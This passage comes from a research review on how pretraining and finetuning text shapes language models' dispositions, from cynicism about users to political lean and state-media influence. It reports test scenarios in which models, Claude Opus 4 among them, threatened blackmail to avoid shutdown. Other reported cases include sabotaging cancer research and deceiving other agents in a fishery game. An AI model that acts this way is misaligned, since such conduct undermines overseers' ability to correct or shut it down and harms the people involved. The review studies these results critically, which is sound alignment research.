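Kumar and colleagues ran several controls to find out what caused these effects. In one, they regenerated the antisocial documents, using instructions and filters to exclude most descriptions of how assistants behave. In another, they used text about misbehaving AI from Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment.

| Training text | Endorsement of the antisocial picture | Alignment rating out of 100 | 12-month survival with one such agent |
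|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.7% | 84 | 5 of 5 groups |
| Antisocial users | 97.8% | 23 | 0 of 15 |
| Antisocial users, little about assistants | 100% | 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Misbehaving AI | 7.8% | 85 | 5 of 15 |

The alignment rating is a second model's score for answers to eight open-ended questions. The effect evidently did not require descriptions of bad assistants, though the filter missed a few. The text about misbehaving AI is a weaker comparison because it barely changed the rating under this recipe.

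Gloomy writing did not explain the results either. The researchers trained a model on sad stories about storms, illness and bad luck in which nobody was to blame. This model rarely attributed bad intent to harmless requests, and it described users as manipulative 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the antisocial models.

The evidence for the persona account is mixed. The antisocial models scored far higher on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and the internal difference between them and the prosocial models lined up with directions for roles such as saboteur and spy. But pushing the models along the combined persona direction changed the amount they sent by at most $0.09, and limiting their drift away from the usual assistant character left the gap between the two groups largely intact. Kumar and colleagues note that these results don't completely rule out a persona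 mechanism.

The game with the random device suggests that the models had learned a claim about people and acted on it. The deception in the fishery and the help with malicious requests look more like the models taking on the character of the people described. Both may have happened. So pessimistic descriptions of people on the web could make a model less trustworthy as well as less trusting.

The main results held up in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. It sent strangers $1.10 after antisocial training and $3.40 after prosocial training, while the original model sent $2.30. In this model, antisocial training did lower trust below its starting point. The fishery results are less convincing. A single antisocial agent again ended every fishery early, but a single prosocial agent also did so in 8 of 15 runs, and groups made up entirely of the original model lasted the year in only 3 of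 5 runs.

### The dose test

Kumar and colleagues also varied the antisocial share of the training text, filling the rest with web pages. When that share was 1%, endorsement of the antisocial picture was 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after training on web pages alone. The 1% share contained only about 130 different documents, each used about three times.

Behaviour did not follow the same curve. Models trained at the 1% share sent strangers $4.38, and those trained entirely on antisocial documents sent $3.51. The $0.87 difference is smaller than the $1.22 standard error in the main version of the test. Models trained at the 1% share on the rewritten documents, which contain little about assistants, had the same 64.4% endorsement but sent $5.41. A small share of antisocial documents clearly changed the models' statements about AI users, but its effect on their treatment of people is uncertain.

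The 1% is also a share of a short training run, 42.6 million tokens in total, on a finished model. One percent of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining text would be 59 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of this length. Far fewer might be enough if the number of documents matters more than their share, but this experiment can't settle that. If the documents had been part of pretraining, the models would also have gone through ordinary post-training afterwards, which they did not do here.

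### Which features of a text matter

Slocum and colleagues ran the most direct test of which features of a text matter, by having a language model revise their documents. Making the documents more consistent with the intended claim and having them support it more directly substantially strengthened the implanted belief. Making them look more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none, which is encouraging for unknown writers. Plain language worked somewhat less well than technical language on some tests.

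A source's track record can still matter when sources disagree. In one of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and examples in the training data showed which outlet was usually right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description for new chatbots 92% of the time. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed, so a model did not have to choose between sources. The web is closer to Berglund and colleagues' experiment because its sources also disagree.

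Ordinary writing is varied, which helps here as it does for learning facts. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and found that making the documents more varied barely changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones.

Detail and reasons probably help too, though the evidence is less direct. Slocum and colleagues built each false claim into a detailed account with background, supporting arguments and consequences, but they did not test the same documents without the reasons. They found that realistic document formats worked better than plain explanatory text. Other researchers have taught models the reasons for good behaviour, but they used curated training data.

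Much of what people write also takes a view of human nature for granted. In about 38% of Kumar and colleagues' documents, the claim about users was accepted background, and in the rest it was a reported finding. The models trained on both kinds together, so the experiment can't show whether assuming a claim changes a model's behaviour as much as asserting it.

Plausible claims are also easier to implant. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well Slocum and colleagues could implant it. Most sincere opinions about people are plausible, so they should be easier to learn than a false law of gravity, but the opposite opinions are usually plausible too.

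The biggest difference between these documents and public writing is that public writers disagree. Every antisocial document gave the same answer about why people use AI, whereas real authors often describe a view in order to reject it. Kumar and colleagues avoided stating claims in the negative partly because earlier work had found that models can adopt claims that their training documents mark as false. An essay that describes cynicism at length in order to refute it could therefore still make a model somewhat more cynical.

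## Pretraining with kinds of text removed or added

Kumar and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues gave extra text to finished models. Changing the text during pretraining is much more expensive, so fewer such experiments exist. Of these, the experiment by Tice and colleagues is the most relevant to public writing, because part of it removed real web text about AI.

### Four models and their training text

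The four models each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on the ordinary text, and another trained on the same text after a filter had removed documents about AI. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice. In one model's documents the systems do what their developers would want, which the field calls aligned behaviour, and in the other's they don't, which it calls misaligned.

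The table gives each model's misalignment rate. The generated documents covered the scenarios behind the "matched" questions but not those behind the held-out ones.

| Training text | Tokens removed or added | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | None | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 50 billion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 5.5 billion added | 51% | 40% |
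| Aligned-AI documents added | 5.5 billion added | 9% | 6% |

In base models, before any post-training, removing natural writing about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Adding aligned documents lowered it by 36 and 34 points, with about a ninth as many tokens.

### What the removed text was

The removal result matters most for people who write on the web, because nobody wrote the removed pages for the experiment. The text removed from pretraining alone amounts to about 36 million essays of 1,000 words.

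The keyword filter removed any document that contained one of about 220 terms, such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer". It also removed documents that mentioned an AI, a robot or something similar if they contained, anywhere in the text, any of over 300 words, such as "dangerous", "kills" and "goals". Tice and colleagues wanted the filter to flag less than 10% of the corpus but catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, so they accepted many false positives.

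As a result, the filter removed much more than gloomy writing about AI. Most of the flagged documents mentioned an AI-like entity and contained a negative word, but the most common trigger words were technical ones such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The removed documents covered science, software, biology and military affairs. An extract from one removed podcast transcript is mostly an advertisement for a course on making professional contacts, followed by a remark about war between intelligent species.

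The experiment therefore can't show which writing raised the misalignment rate. It could have been science fiction, news reports, essays on AI risk or something unrelated to AI's reputation. Tice and colleagues reply that their question was whether writing about AI affects alignment at all, and that developers would need a more precise filter. They add that after post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on general tests, against 49% for the unfiltered model, so a large loss of general ability is unlikely to explain the difference in misalignment.

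None of the models in the study lost an equal amount of text on some other subject. A suitable control may already exist. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained the unfiltered model for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of hazardous biology, along with models of the same size for which a biology filter had removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Giving one of those filtered models the same midtraining and the same questions would show how much of the fall comes from losing any large part of the corpus and repeating the rest.

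### How far the test can be trusted

A model that can't tell the two options apart scores 50%, which isn't far from the unfiltered model's 45% and 40%. A model that chooses by position also scores 50%, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. If a model answers a fraction s of the questions by position and picks the misaligned action at a rate m on the others, then

measured rate = (1 − s) × m + 0.5 × s.

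The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias of the group. For most versions of the prompt, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, s is 0.2, and a true rate of 31% would be measured as about 35%. On that estimate, position bias explains about 4 of the 14 percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered models. It would explain more if the unfiltered model's bias fell outside the 40–60% range.

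The rise from 45% to 51% after adding misaligned documents is harder to interpret. Random guessing would score almost exactly 51%, so the model may have become less certain rather than more inclined to misbehave.

Each condition also had only one training run. Tice and colleagues respond that other research has found training to be surprisingly stable between runs, and that they tested the models at several points during midtraining. In those tests, the model that had trained on misaligned documents from the start became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although it was still receiving the same share of those documents. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up and couldn't explain the drop. The unexplained drop is a reason to distrust small differences between these models, but the effect of the aligned documents is far too large to dismiss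 in this way.

They also checked that a capable model can tell which answer is aligned. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. However, a base model with 6.9 billion parameters could choose the aligned answer for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test of the same approach on a model similar to o4-mini.

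### How closely the added documents matched the questions

The added documents are much less like public writing than the removed ones. For each of the 2,671 matched questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI took the aligned action and about as many in which it took the misaligned one. Their instructions included the scenario, the action the AI took and the action it rejected. Each document had to explain the AI's choice without quoting either option, and could be a news article, a research paper, a lecture or science fiction.

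For the matched questions, then, the model had trained on thousands of paraphrases of the answer. The authors answer this objection mainly with the held-out questions, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from material on AI safety, and both sets repeatedly cover deception, human oversight and the pursuit of power. In many of the printed examples, the aligned option has the AI report something to a person. A model that had learned only that AI systems tell their supervisors things would do well on both sets.

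Learning that rule would still change the model's disposition, though narrowly. Results from personality questionnaires support the narrow reading. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but made little difference to the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, such as agreeableness and extraversion. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits.

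Multiple-choice tests can also have unintended shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The check with GPT-5.2 doesn't rule out similar shortcuts in the alignment questions.

### The weaker result from stories

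Tice and colleagues also tried text that resembled the test much less. One set contained 5,219 versions of out-of-copyright fiction with a kind and loyal AI added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. These versions averaged about 169,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. Another set contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token. Each set made up 1–2% of midtraining, and the models were trained on no other text about AI.

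Both sets did far worse than the scenario documents. But the token stories helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was the being in the stories, which suggests the model had learned something about that character.

The researchers offer several explanations for why their scenario documents worked better. The main reason may be that the documents resembled the questions. They also discussed the AI's behaviour throughout, while most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters. And a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to connect a companion's kindness on a raft with an AI's decision about its own successor.

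All of these explanations are reasons not to expect large effects from ordinary writing. Most public text that shows an admirable character, human or artificial, is more like the novels than the scenario documents, though essays that directly discuss how an AI should act, and why, are closer to the documents that worked.

While labelling documents for the filter, Tice and colleagues found that natural examples of aligned AI were rare. The balance-of-opinion model would therefore predict a large effect from adding many of them, which could partly explain the large gap between the effects of adding and removing text. But the added text was also concentrated and matched to the test, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of rarity, concentration and matching.

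### Adding the documents late

In further runs, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of the generated documents near the end of training, a tenth or less of the original amount. Some models received them only during midtraining. Others received them after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of training data, half of which came from the generated documents. The table gives misalignment rates on the matched questions. All prompts told the model it was an AI.

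| Added documents | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, with text about AI removed | – | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned AI | After midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
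| Aligned AI | After midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |

In the base models, documents added later in training had larger effects in both directions. Late misaligned documents also raised the rate of misaligned choices on held-out questions to 60% and 68%, well above chance. Such text can therefore make a base model favour the misaligned action even in scenarios that weren't in its training data. The main experiment found no effect on held-out questions, but that result applies only to documents spread over the whole of training.

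Public writing is normally spread over the whole of training. A developer can save chosen text for the end, when a small amount has the most effect on the base model, but a web author can't choose when a model trains on their page.

### After post-training

Post-training consisted of supervised finetuning on about 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on about 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, the model with aligned documents throughout still picked the misaligned action far less often than the other three main models. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, that model picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model and 28% for the filtered one.

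This shows that the differences can survive some post-training, but the test was weak. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than four points and left the filtered model's rate unchanged. Tice and colleagues explain that the safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the questions were about deception and power. They also tested the released Olmo 3 7B, an ordinary finished model of similar size. It picked the misaligned action 13.6% of the time, so a model can evidently reach roughly the same rate by other means.

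Removing text about AI made little difference when a model had trained on aligned documents throughout. The rate after post-training was 10.6% with the filter and 12.4% without it. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't worth the effort and the lost data when a developer can add good examples instead.

They then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates stayed roughly the same as after post-training. But finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice made all four main models give extreme answers on unrelated subjects, such as recommending total censorship to a would-be ruler of the world. The aligned documents gave no protection against this, and no pretraining corpus was consistently better than the others at preventing it.

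The most surprising result in the table is for the model pretrained with misaligned documents added throughout. Before post-training, its rate was higher than the unfiltered model's. After identical post-training, its rate was 14 points lower, and 20 points lower on the held-out questions. If this result is real, a large amount of writing about badly behaved AI could make the finished assistant better behaved.

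### Why toxic text can make a model easier to correct

The researchers suggest that the reversal may have the same cause as an earlier result on toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up from 0% to 25% of the corpus, and the team trained each version twice.

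More 4chan text generally made the base models more toxic, but it also made their toxicity easier to reduce. The scores below are automatic toxicity ratings of the models' continuations, from 0 to 100 (most toxic).

| Correction applied | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
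| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means pushing a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the corpus came from 4chan, and rose at higher proportions.

Li and colleagues explain this through the way a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so their directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

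Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j.

A value near 1 means that the concept has nearly the same direction as another, so changing one also changes the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a sequence that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the sequence became more common. The researchers argue that toxicity is likewise entangled with other concepts in a model trained on little toxic text, so later training can't suppress it cleanly. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan text than from that of the model trained without it.

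The benefit was large when the correction method was steering, substantial when it was preference tuning and under two points when it was supervised finetuning. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers say that 10% suited their small models and short training runs, and that developers would have to find their own figure.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic documents made a model produce less toxic text but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. This is consistent with the idea that filtering out a behaviour also removes understanding of it. The study also found that filtering for quality unexpectedly increased toxic output, so a filter can change a disposition it does not select for.

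It is uncertain whether this explains the reversal in the alignment experiment. The models that received misaligned documents late ended up worse than the unfiltered model. Perhaps a model needs to be trained on such text throughout pretraining to form a clear concept of misalignment, but nobody has tested this. The main model's rate had also begun falling in midtraining, before the model was trained on any examples of good behaviour, which a clearer concept could have made more effective. With one run per condition, the safest conclusion is that a worse base model doesn't always become a worse assistant.

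### Removing knowledge and removing a tendency

Filtering works much better against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wanted an openly released model to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, even after outsiders trained it further. They built a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents and flagged any page that contained at least two of the terms. Their stronger filter removed every flagged page, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of midtraining documents. A milder version used a trained classifier to return harmless pages to the midtraining data.

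The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that gave no answer options to compare, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply after pretraining, failed more than ten times sooner.

The filtered models performed well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, so they could still reason with the information that the filter had removed from their training data.

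That helps explain why filtering affects tendencies differently from specialist facts. A specialist fact comes from a small set of documents, and a model that hasn't trained on them usually can't work it out. A tendency doesn't require any particular information. In the alignment test, the prompt describes both actions, so a model can choose to deceive its developers even if its training text contained no deceptive AIs, and that text will still have contained plenty of deceptive people. Removing text about AI changes which action the model predicts an AI would take, but the model can still take the other one.

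Filtering out every example of bad behaviour may also make a model worse at avoiding it, because a model has to recognise an insult or a dishonest plan to reliably avoid producing one. Filtering out a laboratory method doesn't raise this problem, since a model doesn't need to know the method to avoid providing it.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that much the same distinction holds. They compared their results with tests of another team's models, which had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content. Those models were not consistently harder to retrain to behave harmfully than models trained on unfiltered text, and examples in the prompt could still get them to give harmful answers.

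The distinction between facts and tendencies isn't absolute. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, deleting sentences about well-known facts barely reduced a model's accuracy. The effect of removing text seems to depend on how much the rest of the corpus can make up for the loss, which is very little for expert virology but probably a great deal for honesty, ambition or distrust.

O'Brien and colleagues also added documents containing false biology to the training data, hoping to push their models further from the truth. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, without giving them a coherent false belief.

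### Claude's blackmail and the stories about hostile AI

The best-known claim that public writing shaped a commercial model comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In one of its fictional test scenarios, an AI system at an organisation learns from emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from many developers, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

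In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other skills might have had bad side effects. Or safety training might not have covered situations of this kind, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now believe the third explanation accounts for most of the behaviour. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training was ordinary chat, while the test had the model working alone with tools.

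In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that under other names the model relied on expectations about AI it had formed before that training. But the rate was still quite high with the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour.

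Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of generated stories in which an AI behaves well, then on a general set of conversations. They trained a comparison model on only the conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar traps, but they significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. The rewritten novels failed despite containing about 60 times as many tokens. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories followed a written set of principles for Claude's character, but no experiment has shown which difference mattered.

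Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. Behaviour improved during the run, even in the version that hadn't been trained on the special documents beforehand. They take this as a sign that post-training wasn't causing the problem. But the run used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills had contributed.

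These experiments support the view that safety training left a gap and that a model's expectations about AI affect its behavior in that gap. They don't identify where the expectations came from. The technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned them from science fiction. Anthropic was more definite in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes its belief that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Headlines were more definite still, such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

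Anthropic did not report training a model without such text. Its success with good stories doesn't show that the text caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, adding aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate by 36 points, while removing nearly all text about AI lowered it by only 14. The larger drop is better evidence of the effect of the added documents than of the harm done by the existing ones.

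A model could also have learned to blackmail from other parts of the web, such as thrillers and crime reports. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. The model's reasoning, which they print, is that a shutdown would prevent it from serving American interests, its assigned goal, so it should use the affair as leverage. A model could produce that argument from general knowledge of how people pursue goals, without training on any stories about evil machines.

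Models from different companies behaved alike, which could be because they trained on shared web text. But the companies also use similar training methods, and the models were all tested in the same scenario. The pages about hostile AI remain a plausible contributor. To measure how much they contribute, a developer would have to pretrain a sufficiently capable model without them, keeping the crime fiction and the rest of the corpus, and then repeat the blackmail test on it.

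## What the existing web has already done to models' opinions

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the added text or had a model write it. But developers have also trained models for years on text that newspapers, governments and social media users wrote for people. If such text shifts dispositions, models already in use should show signs of it.

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for these signs in six linked studies, most of them about China. The Chinese government scripts some of what newspapers print, so researchers can recognise its wording when it appears elsewhere. They can't trace an opinion this way when bloggers pick it up from each other and put it in their own words.

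### Chinese state media in a public corpus

The researchers compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus built from Common Crawl. One collection held about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had linked to government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

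The comparison used sequences of five words. If aᵢ and bᵢ measure how often sequence i appears in documents A and B, then

similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The score is 1 when two documents use the same sequences in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none. Any pair scoring at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3; one judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%.

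About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%. Most of the matches shared only some passages with a state article, which may be why deduplication hadn't removed them. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

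Waight and colleagues point out that there are about 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison inflates the ratio, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia only on its own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, they matched 0.13% of the corpus, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

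### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models could reproduce phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases and compared its continuations with the real endings. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the longer ending's length.

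By this measure, five GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They had memorised these at least as well as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The result also held for longer phrases and for randomly chosen short passages.

Many of the phrases are slogans, such as calls to strengthen the "Four Confidences", which a model could have learned from any page that quoted them. The test is therefore good evidence that the training data contained the wording, but it can't show how much of it the data contained or whether it changed any opinions.

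### Further training on state media

Only one of the six studies changed what a model trained on. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies of it on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
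- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that had little wording in common with state media

The researchers then gave each copy the same short finetuning on mostly English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a copy that had only been finetuned.

After training on 6,400 scripted documents (at most 3.3 million tokens), the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was.

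This is a causal result, and the comparison with unscripted news shows that the effect didn't come only from training on Chinese newspapers. But the 80% counts only which answer was more favourable, not by how much. The model's training data also contained little other Chinese text that could have offset the new articles, and those articles came last before finetuning. Finetuning on Chinese translations of the instructions weakened the effect. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

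The result for ordinary web pages matters most to independent writers. The original model's answer to one question was that Chinese local elections were fair "to a certain extent". The answer from the model trained on ordinary pages was that they were fair and just, and that China had a multi-party system, which is false. Nobody selected those pages for their opinions. However, people wrote them under censorship, and the filter could only remove pages that shared the state's wording, so the pages are not a sample of free opinion.

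### Asking in Chinese and in English

A model draws more heavily on its training text in a given language when it answers in that language. If Chinese state media had influenced commercial models, their answers should therefore be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to models in both languages, translated each pair of answers into one language, and asked people which answer was more favourable to the government.

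Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. When language models judged instead, they chose it for questions about China 72.6% of the time for answers from GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In each company's pair, the more capable model's answers differed more between languages. Some models also answered more favorably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

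The difference persisted with 952 questions that real people had asked a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Such questions are uncommon, though, since only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the chatbot dataset concerned Chinese politics.

These tests show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Chinese speakers may sincerely write more favourably about their government, and critics may keep quiet. Developers may also have given their models less post-training in Chinese. If the cause is what Chinese speakers write, the web has still shifted the models, though different people wrote the text. If the cause is post-training, the web may have contributed little to the difference.

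A developer's location can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, which was made by a Chinese company and is subject to Chinese regulation, answered more favourably about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the prompts.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study covered 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, the answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

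The pattern mostly disappeared for questions about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't a general tendency to be more positive in certain languages. A shortage of text alone can't explain it either, since Icelandic and Estonian are small languages in countries with a free press. But countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including wealth and what people dare to publish.

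| Evidence | What the researchers varied | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in CulturaX | Nothing | State wording is in a public training corpus |
| Completed phrases | Nothing | Commercial models probably trained on the wording |
| Further training of Llama 2 | The training text | State media can cause more favourable answers |
| Questions in Chinese and English | The language of the question | Language causes a difference; the role of training text is an inference |
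| 37 countries | The language of the question | The difference between languages is correlated with press freedom |

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive and argue that state influence best explains all six together. That is reasonable, but the only causal evidence on training text comes from a small model that learned its Chinese largely from the experiment. The commercial models they tested are also old now. On a companion website, they report that the results held when they repeated the phrase, language and country tests with newer models.

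### Political opinions in open corpora

State media is an unusual kind of web text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked at training data more broadly. They sampled English documents from six datasets used to train three open models and had two language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral.

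| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left per right | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 finetuning data | Supervised finetuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
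| Olmo 3 preference data | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Every dataset leans left. The labels may understate this, because in a test on news articles the labelling models missed 41% of left-leaning items and 25% of right-leaning ones. In the three datasets where the researchers could count articles by news outlet, more also came from left-leaning outlets than from right-leaning ones.

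They then looked at eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, the stance of a dataset is

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents),

which runs from −1 to 1. To measure the models' stances on the same scale, they used 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each, to average out the effects of wording.

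Across the eight issues, the stances of models and datasets had an average correlation of 0.88. Models tended to favour the policies that most documents favoured. On law and order, where most datasets were split almost evenly between support and opposition, most models had no strong view. These results are consistent with models following the balance of opinion in their training text.

### Why a correlation of 0.88 doesn't settle the cause

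The pretraining and midtraining corpora are too alike for a fair test. Their developers collected and filtered them differently, yet their stances have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second one, the model's correlation with the second corpus must lie within

0.88 × 0.96 ± √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)),

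or between 0.71 and 0.98. A model would therefore seem to reflect a corpus it had never trained on. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues, so the figure for Falcon could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98, and the one for Pythia isn't statistically significant.

Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a lean. The Pile has the strongest leftward skew of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, was the only model that leaned towards restricting migration. Pythia gave many unusable answers, so this result is weak evidence against the balance-of-opinion model.

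The political lean of finished assistants could instead come from the data that developers chose for post-training. About 64% of the political documents in Dolma 3 lean left, compared with 86% in the finetuning data. Stances in the finetuning data are also stronger than those in the pretraining and midtraining corpora on five of the eight issues. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. But its answers were less consistent, and its midtraining had included some instruction data. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model.

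Testing whether training text causes a model's political lean requires changing the text. Feng, Park and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), giving models further training on partisan writing. Ceron and colleagues cite it among studies that slightly shifted a model's political lean. Together with the correlation, this makes it likely that the web's political balance contributes to the lean of base models. Nobody has measured the size of that contribution by pretraining otherwise identical models on politically balanced and unbalanced versions of the same corpus.

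### Popular social media posts

Text that takes no position can also affect a model's dispositions. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular, trivial posts make models worse. From a million public posts on Twitter (now X), they selected "junk" posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such responses. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens.

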